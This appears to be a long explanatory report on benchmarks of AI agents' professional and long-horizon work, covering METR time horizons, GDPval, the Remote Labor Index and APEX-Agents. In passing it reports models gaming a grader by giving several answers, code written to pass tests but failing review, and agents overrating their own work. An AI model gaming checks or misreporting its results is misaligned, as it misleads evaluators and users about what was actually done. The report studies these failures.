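To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January update added longer tasks but still had relatively few that the newest models could not do. Results on a handful of long tasks can therefore change the estimate substantially.

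In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The interval almost completely overlaps the one for Opus 4.6, so these results alone don't show which model can handle longer work.

Choices made in the analysis affect time horizon estimates more when few of the test tasks are still hard for the models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in how METR fitted the curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

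The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis treating those times as uncertain. If they were all too high or too low by the typical difference between individual people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because when many people fail a task, the times of the few who succeed understate its difficulty.

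However, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of this reanalysis. An error that doubles every horizon does not change the growth rate. The evidence that horizons are growing fast is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular model's horizon. The trend itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that has not been tested.

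The longer tasks in the November update make it easier to measure the limits of the best models, which are more likely to fail them. But METR mostly had to estimate how long those tasks would take people, because timing them would mean paying several experts to spend a week or more on each one. The human times are therefore less certain for these tasks than for shorter ones.

### Horizons outside METR's software tests

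METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software tasks that require no workplace context, so a long horizon on them doesn't carry over to all work of the same length. A task that takes a contractor two hours might also take much less time for an employee who already knows the code. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

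The gap is especially large when an agent has to operate a computer by finding buttons and menus in screenshots. If horizons there are 40 to 100 times shorter, a model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on these tasks. People find their way around a screen quickly, so a task that takes them little time can still be too hard for an agent. METR's comparison of different kinds of work dates from 2025, and the ratio may have changed since. METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined, but from very different starting points.

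The November update also included work that depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. There was still some progress, as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", Faisal writes, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

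AI companies' data on their own work also suggest shorter horizons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running a trained model).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the horizon at 80 percent success on real work was about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

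Those ratios compare the companies' data with an extrapolation, since Naam's METR figures for these models come from converting their scores on a broader index of AI capabilities. Naam also discusses the objection that some real assignments may be impossible as given. If a fifth of them were, no agent could exceed 80 percent success. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement error alone, and it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messy work.

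### Why length matters less in the MIT study

On METR's tasks, AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) compare this pattern to a crashing wave, in which improving models go quickly from failing to succeeding on tasks of a certain length and the people who do that work get little warning. In ordinary text-based work, the researchers found something closer to a rising tide, with AI improving gradually on tasks of every length.

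Their study has grown since its first version and now covers 6,648 tasks from O\*NET and more than 60,000 evaluations. They used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. They collected up to two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 models. Workers with relevant experience reported how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would. A rating of 7 means the answer is usable without edits, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

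Across all models, 60 percent of the answers were usable without edits, 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. Task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowers the share of usable answers from 60 percent to about 53 percent. With the slope the researchers calculated from METR's data, it would fall to 34 percent.

Mertens and colleagues found no statistically clear link between task length and AI success in roughly half of the occupational groups. Legal work was one of these groups and also had the lowest success rate, at 50 percent, so something other than task length seems to make it difficult for AI.

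A time horizon is a poor summary of such a flat curve. For Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, success falls from 80 to 50 percent when tasks become about 10 times longer. On the MIT curve, the same drop takes tasks more than 100,000 times longer, so a slight improvement in success lengthens the horizon enormously. The researchers calculated a doubling time of only 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, but they prefer to track the success rate itself. On tasks that take people about 90 minutes, the best models went from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

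If progress continued at that pace, AI would give usable answers to between 88 and 97 percent of these tasks by 2030, depending on their length. The researchers regard this as a fast scenario, because computing power may not keep growing as quickly as it has. The projection also covers only tasks they selected beforehand as suitable for a language model.

Mertens and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the difference from METR's results. METR's data include tasks that take people only seconds, but the slope stayed steep when they removed the shortest ones. Analyzing each model separately didn't eliminate the difference either. Workers' errors in reporting task lengths could flatten the curve, but the reports would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the kind of task matters more.

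METR's tasks usually have a definite right result, such as a program that works. One mistake can make the whole result fail, and longer tasks offer more chances to make one. In much office writing, a single mistake matters less. A marketing plan with one weak paragraph may still be usable, whether it would have taken a person a day or a week to write.

The MIT tests also leave out some of what makes long tasks hard. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models answered in no more than 700 words, without opening files or dealing with other people. A report that takes someone three days may involve two days of finding figures and asking colleagues about them. In the MIT study, the model was given those figures in the prompt, whereas METR's agents have to carry out every step themselves. The researchers point out that the word limit might have hurt the models' performance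 on longer tasks, but most answers were well below it.

Grading could also make the curve look flatter than it is. Someone who rates a short answer may miss mistakes that would show up only when the answer is used, and complicated tasks may produce more of these mistakes. But lenient grading probably isn't the full explanation, because success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also depends little on length, even though the judges there reject most of the AI's work.

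## How much paid professional work can AI deliver at an acceptable standard?

A time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete, but not whether a customer would pay for the result. Three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) come closer to measuring that. GDPval covers office work in 44 occupations, the Remote Labor Index covers real freelance projects, and APEX-Agents covers tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The same model can score very differently on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did at least as well as a professional on 71 percent of GDPval's tasks, but passed 23 percent of the APEX-Agents tasks and 2.5 percent of the freelance projects.

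### GDPval: office work compared with an expert's

OpenAI built GDPval around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. People in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a customer's request and a price list, following standards they have to look up online. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

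OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had experts in the relevant occupation grade the results. Each grader saw the request and ranked at least two pieces of work without being told which came from a person. A comparison took over an hour on average. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because the models' work often has a recognizable style, and the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included its name. Graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

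The usual score on GDPval is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. In September 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6 percent. GPT-5.2 reached 71 percent that December, winning 50 percent of comparisons and tying 21 percent. It lost the other 29 percent, so it was past parity even with ties excluded. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent by April 2026, compared with 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later flagship model, reports results on other tests of professional work but none on GDPval.

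The public tasks have been online for more than a year, so developers may have trained their models on them. To test this, Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data to AI developers, had its own experts write 132 new tasks in the same style. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 88.3 percent on the public tasks and 75.8 percent on the new ones. The gap was wider for an earlier model, Opus 5, which scored 85.6 and 62.9 percent. The new tasks may be harder, and Mercor's scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's. But the gap is a reason not to treat scores on the public tasks as a measure of how well models do work they were not trained on.

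A loss on GDPval doesn't always mean that the work is useless. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had lost. The experts most often judged the AI's work acceptable but weaker than the person's, and in 23 percent of cases they preferred the AI's. They rated about 29 percent of the losses bad or worse, including roughly 3 percent that they rated catastrophic, a category for mistakes such as insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis.

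A win doesn't save all of the expert's time, either, because someone has to find out whether the AI's work is good enough. On the public tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and produced satisfactory work 39 percent of the time. If the expert lets the model try once and redoes the failures, the expected time in minutes is

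4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360

The expert is then only 1.12 times faster than when working alone, although the model by itself is 90 times faster. The older GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, slowed the expert down. With GPT-5.5's score and the same working and reviewing times, the speed-up would be about 2.3, and with a model that never failed it would be 3.6. To get beyond that, the expert would have to review faster or review only some of the work. The calculation also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

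### The Remote Labor Index: work that clients had paid for

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought finished jobs from freelancers. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, each with the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's result. Together the projects had cost $143,991 and taken over 6,000 hours. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but a few large ones raise the average cost, and half the projects cost $200 or less.

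Three judges compare each piece of AI work with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time in the first round, compared with 71 percent for GDPval. But it is easy to agree when nearly everything fails, and the researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

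In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent (six of 240 projects). Those six projects were worth $1,720, about 1 percent of the total value, so Manus had succeeded mainly on cheaper work. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.2 percent in early 2026. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 16 percent.

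Import AI (2026), a newsletter, put Fable 5's rate at 16.1 percent that month. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before testing finished. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, still well ahead of any other model. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the benchmark with Scale Labs, now gives 15.8 percent. Developers have released stronger models since, so this figure may understate what AI can do.

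One project was a bathroom redesign. The client supplied a scanned official floor plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of the new room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the picture didn't show the design the client would receive. Fable 5's plan was more accurate and its 3D model more detailed, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept the work as finished.

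Fable 5 also fell short on a smaller job, in which a client wanted a different center stone in an existing engagement ring. Its images looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded.

### How much the setup matters

The July tests used better setups as well as newer models. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026, Epoch AI) reports that the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. According to Scale Labs, those agents also had a budget of $30. By July, agents had a whole day, more money and a desktop with many professional programs. They could use these programs much as a person would, by looking at a screenshot, clicking or typing, and then checking the next screenshot.

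Access to the screen doesn't help if a model is bad at using it. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8 percent when it operated a desktop. The difference is only four projects against two, but it suggests that early models gained little from the extra access. The available programs may also limit agents. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop used in the tests, so agents have to use less capable substitutes.

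The Center for AI Safety found the second agent, which acts as a critic, especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Telling GPT-5 to check its work also helped on GDPval. More than half of its PDF files had contained stray black squares, which disappeared when researchers told the model to convert each page to an image and inspect it. This and other changes to the instructions raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points.

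But better setups don't explain most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index. The benchmark's developers had extended the time limit and added software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only about 4 percent of projects. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same kinds of tools, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but mainly because it costs more for the same amount of text.

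### Why an automated judge got it wrong

Having people judge this work is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its judge was an AI agent that inspected the AI's files and the freelancer's, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set a single threshold for acceptance so that the judge passed about 3 percent of the work of four earlier models, in line with the 3.3 percent that people had accepted. They then used the judge on two models that had not been used to set the threshold.

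| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The Center's explanation is that judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at its shape. An AI judge that can't operate the program reliably will approve the work because the picture looks good. Setting the threshold using weaker models' work couldn't reveal this problem if that work usually had obvious faults.

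The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Developers could therefore use it to check whether a new model is better than the last one, but not to measure what share of projects the model can complete. Without the human judges, the Center would have reported that GPT-5.5 could complete almost one project in five, when the true figure was one in 16.

### Longer projects were not harder

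AI fails more often on longer tasks in METR's software tests. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in its July results, but each model's success rate was about the same or slightly higher on tasks that had taken professionals longer.

Whether AI can complete a project depends more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. Models still can't do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they can finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. When a benchmark mixes these kinds of work, a long project may be easier for AI than a short one. The Center therefore doesn't calculate time horizons for these projects and continues to report the automation rate.

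This result is less certain than METR's because the models completed so few projects. GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes, which leaves a handful in each group when they are divided by project length. On GDPval, where models succeed far more often, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) did find that performance declined steadily with length, and models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours. GDPval tasks mostly produce documents and spreadsheets, so length may matter more there because the tasks are otherwise more alike.

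### APEX-Agents: finding the answer in a firm's files

Mercor created APEX-Agents to test whether AI can work inside a professional firm. To build it, teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 client projects (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). They took roles such as partner and analyst, emailed each other, and produced spreadsheets and reports. The agent can use the files from each project, 166 on average, along with calendars, messages and other office software.

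The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete only by using these materials. In one short task, the agent has to report a company's price-to-earnings ratio, taking the share price from a financial model and the earnings from separate annual accounts. Most tasks require a written answer, and only 58 require the agent to create or edit a file. Other experts tried 96 of the tasks and took an average of 1.4 hours per task.

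Each task has a checklist of up to ten facts that the result must contain, and an AI model checks each one. The agent passes only if it gets every item right. AI grading is more reliable here than for freelance projects, because checking whether a memo contains a certain number doesn't require design software or taste. Vidgen and colleagues compared the AI grader with human experts on 747 items and found that the grader was right 98.5 percent of the time.

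In the first results, from January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed the most tasks, at 24.0 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 at 23.0 percent. The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 passed 40 percent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no agent passed more than 13.4 percent of them in all eight attempts.

Scores then rose quickly. Opus 4.6 had reached 30 percent by February, and Gemini 3.5 Flash later reached 49.6 percent, according to Mercor. But some of the apparent progress came from models giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, which Mercor discovered in July. The original judge checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model that gave three numbers had three chances to pass.

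*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor fixed this. It warned the models not to give several answers and trained a new judge to fail those that did. Some older models' scores fell by more than 20 percentage points. Mercor also cut the benchmark to 80 tasks per field and made sure the files contained everything needed to settle on one answer. Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version in September with 68.6 percent. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 80.1 percent.

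The rise from 24 to 84 percent therefore reflects both better models and clearer tasks, and Bennett and colleagues say the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The rise from 68.6 to 84.2 percent came after that revision, so it is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

Reliability was still a problem in September. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 56.3 percent of tasks on all four attempts. In some tasks, a model found the relevant instructions in the firm's messages on one attempt and did not look for them on the next. An employer who cannot tell which attempts succeeded still needs someone to check the work.

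Scores also vary by field. On the older version of the test, the best models scored about 68 percent in law and 67 percent in consulting but only 56 percent in investment banking, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. That leaderboard ranks models mainly by the average share of checklist items they get right, which is more lenient than the share of tasks passed. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that the public leaderboard runs models at their maximum reasoning effort, so scores from researchers who use the default settings are not directly comparable.

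### Why the same model can match experts and fail freelance work

The table lists GPT-5.2's results and the main differences between the benchmarks. The settings differed, but that can hardly explain the gap between 71 and 2.5 percent.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and tried them on AI | Mostly real freelance jobs |
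| Usual result | Documents and spreadsheets | A written answer | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Information provided | What is needed | Much more than is needed | What is needed |
| Average human time | 7 hours | Under 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | AI with a checklist | Trained people |
| Standard | At least as good as an expert's work | Every item correct | A client would accept it |
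| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 23% | 2.5% |
| Best published score | 84.9% from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, April 2026); 88.3% from Mercor (Opus 5.5, November 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The freelance projects take people the longest, but models did no better on the short ones, so file types and software probably explain AI's failures better than length does. An agent can produce a spreadsheet or a slide deck by writing code, without opening an office program. To redesign a bathroom, it has to build a 3D model, look at it from several angles and notice what is wrong. The few projects that AI completed in 2025 fit this explanation. They included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts, which a model can mostly produce directly as sound, images, text or code.

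GDPval and the freelance projects both provide the information the work requires, so the completeness of the brief doesn't explain the gap between them. It does help explain why models at first did so much worse on APEX-Agents, where the relevant facts are scattered among unrelated files. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of a less complete brief by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42 percent of their original length. Without details such as where to find certain data and how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse. Freelance briefs can also leave out things that are hard to put into words, such as what makes a logo look professional.

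The benchmarks also set different standards. A GDPval grader picks the better of two pieces of work, so an AI's flawed report can win if the expert's report has worse flaws. But a client who commissions a video can't use half of it, even if that half is good. Similarly, an AI passes a task on APEX-Agents only if it gets every checklist item right. In January, Gemini 3 Flash got 39.5 percent of the items right on average but passed only 24 percent of tasks.

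A newer comparison suggests that AI performance depends on the type of output required, even within office work. Mercor and Harvey, a legal AI company, have built a test of 1,749 legal tasks that grades finished documents, such as memos and marked-up contracts. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score, 27.4 percent, but it scores 82.4 percent on APEX-Agents, where most tasks need only a written answer. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of output alone.

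The choice of projects also affects the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming, which is the kind of work AI does best. They also excluded work that involves dealing with clients or working in a team, which is probably harder for AI than producing a file. The 15.8 percent figure therefore applies to these 240 projects and could be too high or too low for freelance work in general.

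### Why high scores would not show that AI can automate a profession

Brand and Burnham argue that even near-perfect scores on all three benchmarks would not show that AI could replace the people who do this work. In each test, the AI receives one set of instructions and delivers one result. Professionals usually have to find out what the client wants, ask questions and revise the work after feedback. They also have to consider their company's policies and strategy, which the tests mostly leave out. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change these jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

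Mercor's own research supports this. Before building APEX-Agents, it surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent an average of 47 percent of their time on the core activities of their jobs. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. If AI did all the core work instantly and nothing else changed, the formula for a partial speed-up gives a limit of 1 / (1 − 0.47), or about 1.9 times the current speed. AI can raise this limit by helping with administration and communication too, but a perfect score on core tasks wouldn't remove it.

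Mazeika and colleagues see more significance in a high score. When calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could learn other work that calculators couldn't do. They argue that an AI that could do every kind of remote work would probably have general abilities that let it learn new jobs as they appeared. But they accept that an AI with a perfect score on their benchmark might still do worse than people at work the benchmark excludes, such as tutoring and project management.

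The disagreement is partly about how well success on a test carries over to other work, which so far has been uneven. Opus 5.5 scored 12.5 percentage points lower when Mercor gave it new tasks in GDPval's style, but still did well. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval but 6.3 percent on the freelance projects. An AI with the general abilities Mazeika and colleagues describe should not do so much worse when the work changes from reports to floor plans.

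## Why does AI still fail at parts of knowledge work?

AI's uneven record on paid work has several possible causes. Developers can train models best on work that a program can check. Small errors can ruin a long task. Jobs depend heavily on knowledge that nobody has written down. Models also struggle with graphical software, misjudge their own work, and may do a task well on one attempt and badly on the next. Newer models have reduced some of these problems much more than others.

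### Results that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best where success is quick and easy to check. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can attempt thousands of proofs and learn from each result. Epoch AI contrasts this with training a robotic arm to load a dishwasher, where a single attempt can take several minutes. Feedback on much office work is also slow. A company may wait months to see results from a marketing plan, and even then it can't be sure the plan caused them.

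Rewarding a model for correct answers can also make it better than the people whose writing it learned from. A model trained only to predict human text learns to write roughly as people do, but a correct proof earns a reward whether or not any person could have found it. On this basis, Epoch AI predicted in early 2025 that AI would become superhuman at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that reliable agents for operating computers would arrive significantly later. It gave about a 60 percent chance that AI would be better than top human mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027.

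Progress in mathematics since then has been very fast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in about six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem. Counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind of result to check, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

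AI is similarly strong at theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, each with an answer that a program can check but that is hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially marked several more answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' own solutions.

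Even in mathematics, AI fails at most of the hard problems people give it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and in October published results on 372 of them. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty, and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

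But a low success rate matters less when a program can discard the failures. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a widely used program for checking proofs. If an AI produced 4,000 bathroom designs and 372 were good, the client would have to look through all 4,000 to find them. Checkable answers therefore help both when developers train the model and when people use it.

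Open-ended work has neither advantage. In the MIT study of office tasks, workers rated only about a quarter of AI's answers better than an average worker's, although most of those models are much older than the ones that solved the mathematical problems. AI is even weaker at design, as the freelance projects show, but it is improving quickly.

The same contrast exists within physics. A physicist has to choose a question and turn it into a calculation before there is an answer to check. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents do this badly. They dwell on uninteresting details and rarely switch to a simpler problem when the original proves too hard.

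### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, it completes about 90 percent of 100-step tasks and 37 percent of 1,000-step tasks. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

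The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a model of time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50 percent horizon *h* is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

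2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting this to 80 percent gives *t* = 0.32*h*, so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80 percent horizon would be just under four hours. METR's estimate was 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's fitted curve |
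|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 30% |

The agent fails more short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts and completes more long ones. One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because the riskiest decisions come early. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that Ord adopted this view in 2026 and gave up the constant rate.

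Zhao shows that the curve doesn't support that conclusion either, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. If an agent had a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, and its risk of failure stayed constant within each task, it would complete 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 47 percent of ten-hour tasks and 44 percent of 20-hour tasks. Success barely falls between 10 and 20 hours because the agent fails nearly all of the hard tasks at both lengths and completes most of the easy ones. In Zhao's model, when an agent's 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, its risk of failure within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

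Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same METR task several times, all of its runs ended the same way in 83 percent of cases. If the runs had been independent, that would have happened in about 60 percent of cases. Many failures therefore come from something about the task that the particular model can't handle, and only some are due to chance.

Making a task longer can also make each step harder. In four experiments, Zhao gave two openly available reasoning models a task whose steps a program could check, then asked for twice as many steps. Each time, the models became less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to consult. The task was artificial, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real work. But the result means that estimating success on a long task by multiplying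 a fixed success rate per step can make the task look easier than it is.

Newer models have greatly reduced this problem. In Ord's model, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate. The horizon has risen from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about a working week for the best models, which would make the failure rate roughly 600 times lower, though Ord's model fits only loosely and the tasks have changed. Agents can also recover from some mistakes. If a program crashes, the agent sees the error message and can try again, so mistakes do the most damage when nothing reveals them.

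### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lack of published knowledge is now a minor obstacle for the best models. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web access, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems. For one problem, a person would have had to look up a research paper just to understand the notation. The models had apparently memorized much of the literature.

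Jobs also depend on things that no paper contains, such as which customers get exceptions, what the boss dislikes in a report, and why the team abandoned a similar plan last year. Employees learn these things over months of being corrected. A model normally starts each task with only its training and whatever the user or the scaffold provides. The scaffold can save notes from earlier work, but they help only if the agent recorded the right things and finds them again.

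Some skills are hard to write down. Epoch AI points out that instructions for video-editing software are easy to find online, but the expertise needed to judge whether each frame is good enough arguably doesn't exist in any readable form. If so, developers have no text to teach a model this skill and no easy way to check its work in order to reward it.

AI models do worse when they lack context. GPT-5, for example, got weaker results on GDPval when the instructions were shortened. Recent gains on APEX-Agents suggest that newer models are better at finding context that somebody has written down.

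There is much less evidence on whether AI can learn unwritten knowledge on the job. The main benchmarks of professional work reset the agent before each task, so they can't measure whether it would be more useful after six months at a company than on its first day. In early 2025, Epoch AI listed long-term memory among the breakthroughs that AI still needed before it could do all valuable work.

### Why code can pass its tests and fail a review

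Tasks in graphical software combine several of these problems, which helps explain why AI time horizons are so much shorter there than in programming. Working from screenshots slows each practice attempt, and automated checks often can't measure the quality of a finished drawing.

Even in programming, an automatic check may cover only part of what people want. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with manual review of an AI agent's code on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often did what the task required but rarely passed manual review. It lacked its own tests or documentation, broke the project's formatting rules, or was poorly written in other ways.

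In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four of the projects' maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, to review 296 AI-written changes that addressed 95 known problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR measured the AI's approval rate against 68 percent instead of 100. Even with this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests.

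Some rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. Rewarding a model for passing tests does little to discourage faults that the tests don't detect. Models also fail to follow conventions partly because they lack a regular contributor's knowledge of the project's practices.

Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more of its changes approved than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now code that worked but was of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. It was the most recent model in the study, so the results don't show how today's models would do. Overall, the maintainers' approval rate seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but that difference largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best available when released.

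The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Without a reviewer, an agent has to notice its own mistakes, and agents often don't, which is why a critic helped them on the Remote Labor Index. Even models that reason well can assess themselves poorly. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra dismissed two of the physics problems as impossible, though both had solutions.

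People could do much less checking if agents reliably flagged their own doubtful results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80 percent confidence, they are right closer to 80 percent of the time. But even a perfectly calibrated agent's ratings can be useless for deciding what to check, for example if it succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and reports 70 percent confidence on every one.

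An AI system's confidence has to be higher when it succeeds than when it fails. In one study, this ability generally improved on one of two benchmarks, a simulation of airline customer service. It didn't improve noticeably on the other, GAIA, which tests research and other tasks for a general assistant, and some of the newest models were worse at it there than earlier ones.

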